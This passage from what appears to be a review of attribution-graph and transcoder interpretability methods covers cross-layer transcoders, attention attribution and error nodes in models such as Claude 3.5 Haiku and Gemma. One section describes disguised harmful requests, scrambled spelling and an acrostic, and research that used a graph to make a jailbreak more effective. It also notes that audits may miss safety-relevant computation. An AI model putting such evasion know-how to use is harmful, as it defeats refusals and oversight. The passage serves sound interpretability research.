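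The CLT in the example makes no reconstruction errors, so its completeness and replacement scores would be perfect despite the missing step. Checking that the replacement model's outputs match the original's wouldn't reveal the missing step either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacement models for four language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompts per model for each stage of a memory task. For the smallest model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 98.7% of cases. The paper concludes that the quality of the transcoders can't explain why it found no "extractive circuits" at that size. The high agreement does make large reconstruction errors an unlikely explanation. But the transcoders could produce the same tokens through different steps, so the graphs could lack such a circuit even if the model had one.

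The Boolean study came out of a one-week research sprint, and its main example is very small. A lookup table is small with two pairs, but with 20 pairs a table of all the yes inputs would need over a million entries, while the network would need 41 neurons. In a language model, such a shortcut may often be too large to be practical, so a CLT would have to learn the intermediate steps. The example proves that a CLT can hide a real step and explains why training might encourage this, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

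### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers then looked for traces of the effect in real models. They trained a CLT and PLTs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number in the PLTs stayed about the same across layers.

One test on Gemma 2 2B measured how much of the direct positive input to the most likely token came from each layer, using 45 or 60 prompts (the write-up gives both numbers). All layers contributed about equally with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whereas almost all the input came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The CLT and the PLTs came from different groups, so other differences in training may also have affected the result.

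Both results fit the theory, but we would also expect them from a CLT that works as intended. If a concept persists through the model and later layers only amplify it, an early feature should replace the later ones, and activity should shift towards the early layers. The researchers acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to one that skips a real step.

Their most concrete example is the MIT License, a short legal text attached to a great deal of open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The two kinds of dictionary give different accounts of why:

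| | PLT graph | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| Main late features | "Sell" in any form; lists of present-tense verbs | "Sell" in any form; the commas in this particular list |
| Where their input comes from | Features for "and/or", software licences and the verbs in the list | Mostly features in the first two layers, which respond to single tokens or are always active |
| Suggested mechanism | General grammar, with some memorised wording | Memorised wording |

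The researchers tested the verb-list features, for which they found no counterpart in the CLT. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at 0.7 times their strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence, which Gemma can't have memorised.

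These experiments make it likely that Gemma uses something like a grammatical feature here, and that the CLT graph omits it. They don't prove that the rest of the PLT graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma may actually look up the memorised text, and that the PLTs may have added steps Gemma doesn't take.

The CLT's bias towards shortcuts makes some parts of the Dallas graph more credible than others. Texas appeared despite this bias. Together with the swap and the neurons in Llama, this is good evidence that the Texas step is the model's own. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a CLT could produce it by merging two steps into one. Haiku may well have a real shortcut too, but the CLT graph probably can't show how large it is. For the same reason, a CLT graph without an intermediate step is weak evidence that a model has memorised an answer.

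### Cross-checks and remedies

Researchers can respond to these problems by testing each graph, by comparing graphs from different dictionaries, or by changing how they train the dictionaries.

Tests work best when the model itself produces the later effects. In the Boolean network, the decisive experiment is to block what the first layer passes to the second. The equivalent for Dallas would be to keep the Dallas features intact, remove the Texas information between two layers, and see whether Haiku still answers "Austin". If it did, the shortcut would be enough to produce the answer on its own.

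By default, the *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching, which recomputes the transcoder features after each change, so the change spreads from feature to feature. The library also offers constrained patching. Ameisen and colleagues consider iterative patching less suitable for checking a graph, because errors build up as features are repeatedly recomputed. Within the patched layers, it also shows how the replacement model responds, when the question is whether that model follows the original model's steps.

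A good test also needs a control, because any large enough intervention can disturb a model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* pairs each set of labelled features with a random set that has the same number of features in each layer but is drawn from outside all the labelled groups. If suppressing the random set changed the answer "Austin" just as often as suppressing the "Texas" features, there would be little evidence that the answer depends on Texas in particular.

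Comparing a CLT graph with a PLT graph is a cheap check for any model that has both dictionaries. A step that appears only with PLTs is a good candidate for an intervention. But PLTs don't provide the truth either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes a case in which a transcoder for a single layer goes wrong. The layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

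$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

On varied data, the transcoder learns almost exactly these terms. Olah then made 5% of the data copies of one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and outputs the whole answer. This is sparser than using three features, but the layer itself processes $p$ like any other input. The transcoder memorised more when $p$ occurred more often and when the sparsity penalty was stronger. Widely copied texts such as the MIT License might have a similar effect on real dictionaries of either kind.

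Olah also tried a remedy, Jacobian matching, which compares the transcoder's table of derivatives with the layer's. In the absolute-value layer, each output responds only to its own input. The memorising feature makes each of the first three outputs respond to all of the first three inputs, even though the outputs at $p$ are correct. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

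$$\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \|_F^2$$

Calculating this in full would take a great deal of compute, but comparing the effects of small random changes gives an estimate with much less. The penalty removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't recommend a perfect match in real models. When several concepts share neurons, part of the Jacobian reflects that sharing, and a transcoder shouldn't copy that part.

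The paper with the Boolean example proposes two changes to CLTs. The first is to penalise the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalised as much as four features. The second is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute, but a feature could still skip a step within those five layers. Neither change had been tested systematically. In an informal trial of the separate penalty on Qwen 3 models, the distribution of active features across layers hardly changed, and the training settings became harder to tune.

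## A repeated name and a multiple-choice question: the missing account of attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features, at the position where the name first appears, to "say Sally" features and the output. These edges may well be faithful to the model, but they explain very little, because anyone can guess that the second "Sally" came from the first. They don't explain why attention heads at the last position drew on "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

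Researchers already had a likely explanation in induction heads, which small models without MLP layers contain. These heads continue repeated text by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it last time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could reveal this mechanism, so their own method might be a step backwards for this prompt.

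Their second example asks Haiku when World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. It took a separate investigation to find three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

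### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Both failures come from the step that makes the edges of the graph add up. Suppose an attention head moves a vector $v_j$ from position $j$ to position $i$ with attention weight $A_{ij}$. A small change elsewhere in the model can affect both factors:

$$d(A_{ij}\, v_j) = A_{ij}\, dv_j + v_j\, dA_{ij}$$

The first term is the change in what the head moves, and the second is the change in how much it draws from that position. Freezing the attention pattern sets the second term to zero. The "Sally" features keep their edges because they affect what the head moves. The "Aunt" features matter mainly because they help direct attention to "Sally", and the graph has no edge for that influence, however strong it is. It also has no edge for the influence of "correct answer" features that attract attention to option B.

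The usual checks don't reveal this gap. Constrained patching also keeps the recorded attention patterns, and the completeness score only measures how much of each node's input comes from features with those patterns fixed.

The graph also doesn't show which heads carried an edge, because each edge is a sum over every head, and every sequence of heads, that connects the two features. Ameisen and colleagues found that these omissions made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. Later work, including *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* and *DifFRACT*, has often kept attention patterns frozen too.

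### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced QK attribution, which explains a head's attention in terms of features. It starts from the attention score, the number that a head computes for two positions before the softmax function turns its scores into weights that sum to one. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the query position, which receives information, and $x_k$ the residual stream at the key position, which may supply it. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the score is

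$$s = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. So if both vectors are sums, the score splits into a sum of products, just as $(a+b)(c+d) = ac + ad + bc + bd$.

The next step is to write both vectors as sums of features. Kamath and colleagues use an SAE for the residual stream at every layer, with feature activations $a_i$ and feature directions $f_i$. Multiplying out gives

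$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k} \left(f_i^T\, W_{QK}\, f_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. The sum equals the score exactly when the bias and error terms are included. If a model normalises the vectors first, that step needs a linear approximation. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix in the middle depend on where the two tokens are, so part of the score reflects position as well as features.

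Given a longer version of the prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad ...", Haiku continues with "Sue". The table splits one head's score for attending from the last "Mary" to "Sue" into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues describe these features, but the numbers are invented. Activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two activations and the match between the features.

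| Query-side feature | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" (1) | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 | 1 × 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

The score is 4.2 if we ignore biases and errors, and 3.8 of it comes from the two pairs on the diagonal. Haiku showed the same pattern, with two strong matching pairs and weak cross terms. The heads thus attended to "Sue" both because it had followed "Mary" before and because it was an aunt's name.

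One rule couldn't produce this table. If the head multiplied one weighted sum of query features by one weighted sum of key features, the table would have rank 1, and the products along its two diagonals would be equal. Here the products are 2.0 × 1.8 = 3.6 and 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12. Even two pairs simplify what happens in Haiku. For instance, the researchers found that the query-side bias interacts with general name features, which gives these heads a standing preference for names.

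### Assigning edges to heads

A head's attention matters for the answer only if the head carried information the model used. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph.

In a transcoder graph this is hard because an edge can span many layers. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer and ten layers in between, there are $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible sequences of heads, not counting the different positions the information could pass through.

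The researchers avoid this problem by building the graph from the SAE features of every layer, so that each edge connects adjacent layers and passes through at most one head at a time. The loading of head $h$ on the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^T\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $a$, $v$ and $p$ are each feature's activation, direction and position, $O_h V_h$ is the head's output-value matrix, and the last factor is the recorded attention weight. The rest of the edge passes through the MLP layer or straight along the residual stream. To explain an edge between two positions, a researcher picks the heads with the highest loadings and then looks up the feature pairs behind their attention scores.

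This solution gives up the main advantage of transcoders over SAEs, which is that edges across MLP layers are linear. The researchers therefore use gradients that may hold only for the prompt being analysed. They also tried two designs with separate features for the attention layers, but these accumulated larger errors from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

### The two prompts again

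The extended method found two steps on the Aunt Sally prompt. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the previous token. Their scores come mostly from query-side "first name" features paired with key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads move the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. At the final "Aunt", other heads then attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

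To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the heads use them to compute attention. They left intact the information that the heads could move. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. Because the attention patterns were free to change, this experiment tests an influence that ordinary attribution graphs leave out by design.

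The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of all heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They did not study the role of position, which could matter if a text mentioned two aunts.

For the multiple-choice question, the team had already hypothesised that information about the letter B moves to the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. The last position would then attend to that token because of the feature and pick up the letter. The QK attributions supported the part about attention. The query-side bias, which is the same on every prompt, gives the relevant heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers, and features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthen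 it.

The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, in some cases also adding them to option A or option C. They made these changes only on the key side, and report that the effects on Haiku's answer supported the mechanism.

It is still only partly clear how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945, as the year the war ended, with features for the end of World War II in the question, but error nodes hide the connections between those positions. The extension explains how Haiku selects an option once the "correct answer" features are active on it, but not how those features become active.

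### Opposites and yes-or-no questions

Other prompts revealed steps that are harder to guess from the text. Haiku completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph contained edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain the reversal. Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried these edges. Suppressing query-side "opposite" features in those heads made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku instead predicted words close to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing key-side "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

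The team also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether a banana is red. It said yes to the first and no to the second. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from features on "banana". These inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. The answers differed because the edge was carried by what the researchers call concordance heads for yellow and by discordance heads for red. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

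The researchers then suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. Attention in the concordance heads fell, attention in the discordance heads rose, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" required a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because a statement has to fit in several ways to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

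The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. The heads respond to "5" or "6" together with features for numbers that are five apart. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku first calculates 18+5 and then compares the result with 23. That step could be missing from their dictionary, but the banana experiment shows that such heads can determine an answer. Haiku may therefore check a sum using a different mechanism from the lookup table it uses to calculate one.

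### Costs and limits

QK attribution produces very long lists. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score includes 10,000 feature pairs, and with 200 at each position it includes 40,000. A prompt of 30 tokens has 465 pairs of positions for each head, counting each position's attention to itself. Ranking the feature pairs by size and examining only heads with high loadings makes this manageable, but Kamath and colleagues describe the approach as somewhat brute force.

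An attention score also doesn't determine the attention weight by itself, because softmax makes positions compete. In the invented example, suppose "Sue" has a score of 4.2 and the only other position scores 2.2. "Sue" then receives

$$\frac{e^{4.2}}{e^{4.2} + e^{2.2}} \approx 88\%$$

of the head's attention. Removing the key-side "name of an aunt or uncle" feature lowers the score of "Sue" to 1.8 and its share to about 40%. But if the other position's score rose to 4.2, the share of "Sue" would fall to 50% without any change in the table. A complete explanation would also cover why the head didn't attend elsewhere. QK attribution provides the numbers for every position, including negative ones, but a person still has to search them for the important cases of inhibition.

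*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) accounts for competition differently. It measures a component's effect on a later head as the standard deviation of the component's contributions to the head's attention scores, taken across all the positions the head could attend to. A contribution that is the same at every position gets a value of zero, because adding the same number to every attention score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

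A further difficulty is attention superposition, in which a single behaviour is spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for it using multi-token transcoders. These are dictionaries for attention layers in which each feature moves between positions through its own mix of the layer's attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked worse on inspection.

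The spread also extends across layers. In an 18-layer model, one SAE trained on attention values from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. Jermyn and colleagues present all these findings as preliminary. If they hold, explaining heads one at a time can split up a single mechanism.

Labels for heads need similar caution. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role on one prompt, but don't expect them to play only that role elsewhere. HeadVis, an open-source tool described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, lets researchers examine a head's attention on a broad range of text. The head's behaviour there can look quite different from its behaviour on a narrow dataset. The tool can also attribute a head's behaviour to SAE features.

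### Replacing the attention layers

Researchers can replace the original heads with simpler ones instead of explaining them, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to perform induction, but the team couldn't solve some training problems. Multi-token transcoders were easier to train and produced many readable features, including one that attends to surprising items, such as a 2 in a list of 1s. But they reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns.

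SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues added features from these SAEs to attribution graphs to show at which layer and position attention had acted. They found this less useful than expected because the new features often resembled those already in the graph.

A group outside Anthropic built a working replacement for attention layers, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), and introduced it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). The researchers combined Lorsa with transcoders in a 2-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, including the feature pairs behind the attention scores. The model was too limited to show much else.

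In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a larger open model, and illustrated them with the Dallas prompt. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which calls the combination a complete replacement model. Each Lorsa node lists the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention and the total contribution of individual features on either side.

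This is the closest public counterpart to Anthropic's extension, but not a reproduction. The Lorsa heads are learned substitutes, so they raise the same concern about mechanistic faithfulness as transcoders do, since they could attend to the right positions for different reasons from the original heads. The announcement presents a tool and does not test the Haiku findings. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer, head loadings and interventions on the multiple-choice mechanism. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have repeated this full procedure on an open model.

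Individual parts of the procedure work on open models. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, an informal LessWrong post, used SAE features to study what information attention heads move in Gemma 2. What many heads moved seemed readable, but the feature labels were often poor and many heads appeared to be in superposition.

### Making attention sparse

Another option is to change the model so there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate for every pair of positions in every head. A gate opens with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and a closed gate blocks all information between the two positions. The researchers then train the model further to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss under a set limit. The sparse version of GPT-2 uses 0.22% of its possible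 attention connections, and the sparse version of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, uses 0.44%.

| GPT-2 | Original | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (lower is better) | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Heads needed to explain 90% of a copying task | 61 | 9 |
| Heads behind 80% of the link from "large" to "small" | More than 40 | 5 |
| Time to attribute one graph's edges to heads | Several hours | Several minutes |

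In the graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", an edge links "large" to "small". To find the heads behind this edge, the researchers block one head at a time in the frozen calculation and measure how much the edge changes. This method works with CLT features and avoids listing every path, but it counts a path through two heads towards both. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in the sparse model.

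The researchers say their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues on opposites, but the match is loose. In Haiku, intervening on query-side "opposite" features had the most effect. In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features mainly affected the keys, and features for bracketed tokens had the most influence on the queries. The two models may solve the task differently. The additional training may also have reorganised GPT-2, so the nine copying heads don't necessarily show how the original model copies. Sparse attention is more useful for someone choosing which model to deploy than for someone explaining a model already in use.

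Two approaches from 2026 leave the model unchanged and don't rely on a dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small subspaces in which a query and a key have to match to produce a high attention score. They found such subspaces in large language models for semantic categories and for binding (linking items that belong together), and could attribute attention scores to these subspaces. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested binding as another way for Haiku to connect the letter B with 1945 in the multiple-choice question.

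*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weight matrices themselves into subcomponents. On any prompt, an attention score is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\sum_{c,c'} (\varphi_t \cdot V_{Q,c}) \left(U_{Q,c}^T\, R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}\right) (V_{K,c'} \cdot \varphi_{t'})$$

Here $\varphi_t$ and $\varphi_{t'}$ are the activations at the two positions, $V$ and $U$ are the input and output directions of the subcomponents, and $R_\tau$ depends on the distance between the positions. The formula includes position, which the analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt left out. A researcher can select a few pairs of query and key subcomponents and see their combined contribution to a head's attention scores across the whole prompt. The number of pairs still grows with the product of the numbers of query and key subcomponents, and because of softmax, the attention weight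 at each position still depends on the scores at the others.

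## A scrambled request and an unknown name: computation the graph leaves out

In the acronym graph, error nodes supplied 14% of the input to one important step, and the rest of the graph was still readable. On some prompts, they supply nearly all of the input. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malicious software, with letters out of order and capitals scattered through the words, and Haiku refuses. The graph has refusal-related features on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace ends there.

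Haiku may have deciphered the request, or it may treat scrambled spelling itself as suspicious. The graph fits both explanations, but we would need to know which is right to predict whether a different disguise would avoid a refusal.

Attribution graphs show more of the path to a refusal when the request is plainly worded. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, feed into general "harmful request" features, which then lead to a refusal.

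### Why unusual text produces large errors

Training a CLT lowers its average error over the training text, and rare patterns have little effect on that average. A pattern that appears once in ten million tokens would occur roughly 1,600 times in the 16 billion tokens used to train the largest CLT for Haiku. Failing to reconstruct it would add only a ten-millionth of its error to the average. Because the number of features is limited, training tends to favour more common patterns. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the unexplained computation to their dictionaries being too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent.

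Scrambling probably makes this worse by breaking familiar words into short fragments, so that features for the usual tokens stay inactive. However Haiku reassembles the fragments, it rarely has to do so on ordinary text, so the CLT was trained on few examples of that computation.

The dictionary's training text matters too. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries they trained only on pretraining text, the general text a model learns from before it becomes a chat assistant. They take this as a hint that Haiku forms its general concept of a harmful request during fine-tuning. The finding also suggests that researchers studying a rare behaviour could add many examples of it to the dictionary's training text, but this only works for behaviours they already know about.

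This is a serious weakness for safety audits, because attackers deliberately write prompts that don't look like ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. They think an audit that uses attribution graphs and finds nothing should only slightly lower suspicion that the model is dangerous.

This failure is easy to see because a graph full of error nodes gets a low completeness score, whereas a missing account of attention doesn't affect the score. Each error node also belongs to one layer and one token position, so the graph still indicates where the missing information is. A researcher could patch the activations at those places, without needing a dictionary, to test whether they affect the refusal, but this wouldn't reveal what the activations represent.

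A disguised request can also produce a readable graph. Lindsey and colleagues traced another disguised request, in which the first letters of ordinary words spell out a dangerous topic. Haiku began to comply and then refused. The graph showed competing circuits for complying and refusing. It also showed, unexpectedly, that features marking the start of a new sentence help the refusal take over. The researchers used this finding to make the attack more effective, which is fairly good evidence that they understood part of the mechanism.

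Error nodes also cause problems on ordinary text, especially when an answer takes many steps, because the losses multiply along the path. The review of circuit research by five organisations, also led by Lindsey and colleagues, reports that error nodes are often "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits.

They also make it hard to interpret a missing step. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the final word of the second line are sometimes active before the line begins. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word.

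### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Some computation is missing from the graph even when the dictionary has all the right features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. Haiku replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. It answered "Basketball" when they asked the same question about Michael Jordan.

The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. In any conversation with the assistant, other features switch these on, so Haiku declines by default. "Unknown name" features add to the effect, and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. Features related to sport push Haiku to name a sport, but on the Batkin prompt they are too weak to override the refusal.

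On the Jordan prompt, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" features, which respond to questions about people and things that Haiku is likely to know. Both groups inhibit the "can't answer" features, which suppresses the default refusal. The features for Jordan and basketball then determine the answer.

An ordinary graph of the answer "Basketball" leaves out this inhibition. Invented numbers for one "can't answer" feature show why:

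| Input from | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistant" features | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Unknown name" features | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Known answer" features | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Pre-activation | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation, if the threshold is 1 | 3.5 | 0 |

On the Jordan prompt, the feature's activation is zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero and it has no influence on the output. The graph therefore has no node for it and omits the contribution of −2.5, which is the reason Haiku doesn't refuse. The graph explains why Haiku said "Basketball" rather than "Tennis", but not why it answered instead of refusing.

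A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, because the formula for its inputs works whether or not the feature exceeds its threshold. Choosing which of 30 million features to add is difficult. To find the relevant ones, the researchers compared pairs of prompts with known and unknown names and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features stand out on the Batkin prompt, and the researchers could then trace what suppresses them on the Jordan prompt. "Batkin" takes up two tokens and "Jordan" one, which would matter for patching activations position by position but not for comparing lists of features.

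To find a suitable pair, researchers have to guess what the model might have done instead, and attribution graphs were attractive partly because they avoided such guesses. Lindsey and colleagues list questions of the form "Why does the model not do X?" among those their method handles badly, such as why a model fails to refuse a harmful request.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that needs no second prompt, in which researchers switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive features turn on. With 235 active features per token position, a 30-token prompt would need about 7,000 runs. The search could also miss features that are suppressed by more than one active feature. Both the Michael Jordan features and the "known answer" features inhibit "can't answer", so switching off any one of them might not activate it.

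### Testing the suppression

The researchers tested the circuit by changing each group of features on both prompts. The strengths in the table are relative to the features' ordinary activations:

| Prompt | Features changed | Strength | Haiku's likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | Refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | Chess (51%), tennis (14%), refusal (9%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | Chess (39%) |
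| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | Chess (88%) |
| Jordan | None | | Basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | Refusal (54%), basketball (34%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | Basketball (99%) |

Most of these results fit the circuit. Activating "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt makes Haiku name a sport for an invented person, and suppressing them on the Jordan prompt makes its answer about a famous athlete sound uncertain. The circuit does not explain why the sport Haiku names for Batkin is so often chess.

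The last row contradicts the graph. Strengthening the "unknown name" features should have activated the "can't answer" features and produced a refusal, but those features stayed at about 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt. Stronger interventions broke the model before it refused. Lindsey and colleagues consider this a case of mechanistic unfaithfulness and say such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

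The interventions also had to be very strong. On the acronym prompt, reversing features at a strength of −1 was usually enough, but these experiments used strengths between 5 and 20. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. An intervention this large may also push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, so the changes in its answers are weaker evidence of what happens in an ordinary run.

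The same features help explain a real error. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of their study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt and inactive on the Batson prompt. Suppressing them on the Karpathy prompt eventually led Haiku to apologise instead. Activating them strongly on the Batson prompt made it say he had written "The Batson Principle", a nonexistent book on business ethics.

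These features therefore seem to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Haiku knows the answer. An ordinary graph of the false title would show how Haiku arrived at a well-known paper in Karpathy's field, but it would miss the more useful explanation of why Haiku didn't decline to answer, which depends on features with little or no activity.

### Long prompts and large graphs

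The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. With 100 active features at each token position, a 20-token prompt has about a million possible edges, and a 100-token prompt has about 25 million.

Researchers therefore limit what they trace. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* did not extend the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes at most 7,500 feature nodes, the default limit in *circuit-tracer*, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory and the remaining nodes are unlikely to matter. If 100 features were active at each position, that limit would cover 75% of them on a 100-token prompt but only 7.5% on a 1,000-token prompt.

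Written reasoning is also hard to analyse, because each graph explains a single output token. When a model reasons over several paragraphs, it is often unclear which token is decisive. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a good graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, not counting experiments to check it. At that rate, analysing every token in a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, which is impractical.

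Much of the time spent reading a graph goes on features with necessary but obvious roles. In an addition prompt, many features only indicate that the text is about numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output a number. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it arrives at 95. The same feature also often appears at several neighbouring token positions, usually with similar edges.

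Better tools may reduce this burden, but Lindsey and colleagues believe that some of the complexity is in the model itself. Studies that don't use transcoders give some support to this view. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) found that 13 language models needed, on average, a large proportion of the connections between their components to keep their output essentially unchanged, though the number varied considerably between inputs. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of the model, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the likeliest next tokens. A small graph may therefore explain the top answer while leaving out much of what shapes the rest of the distribution.

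### Features that are too specific

A label such as "say Austin" in these graphs does not necessarily stand for a single, general feature. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say during" feature using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". Such a feature would be active on all twelve, but every feature they examined was active on only some of them.

This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, so a feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. Either problem can make one mechanism look like several. If two prompts activate different "during" features, their graphs share no "during" node even if the model treats them alike. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard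 the overlap between graphs as a lower bound on how much the underlying mechanisms share.

Features became less general as the CLT grew. A larger dictionary captures more of the computation and leaves fewer error nodes, which would help with the scrambled request, but it splits concepts more finely. Researchers can group related features into supernodes, but this takes more manual work and loses some information. Ameisen and colleagues think dictionaries will need a hierarchy of general and specific features. They suggest Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, as a possible step in that direction.

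### Automatic readers

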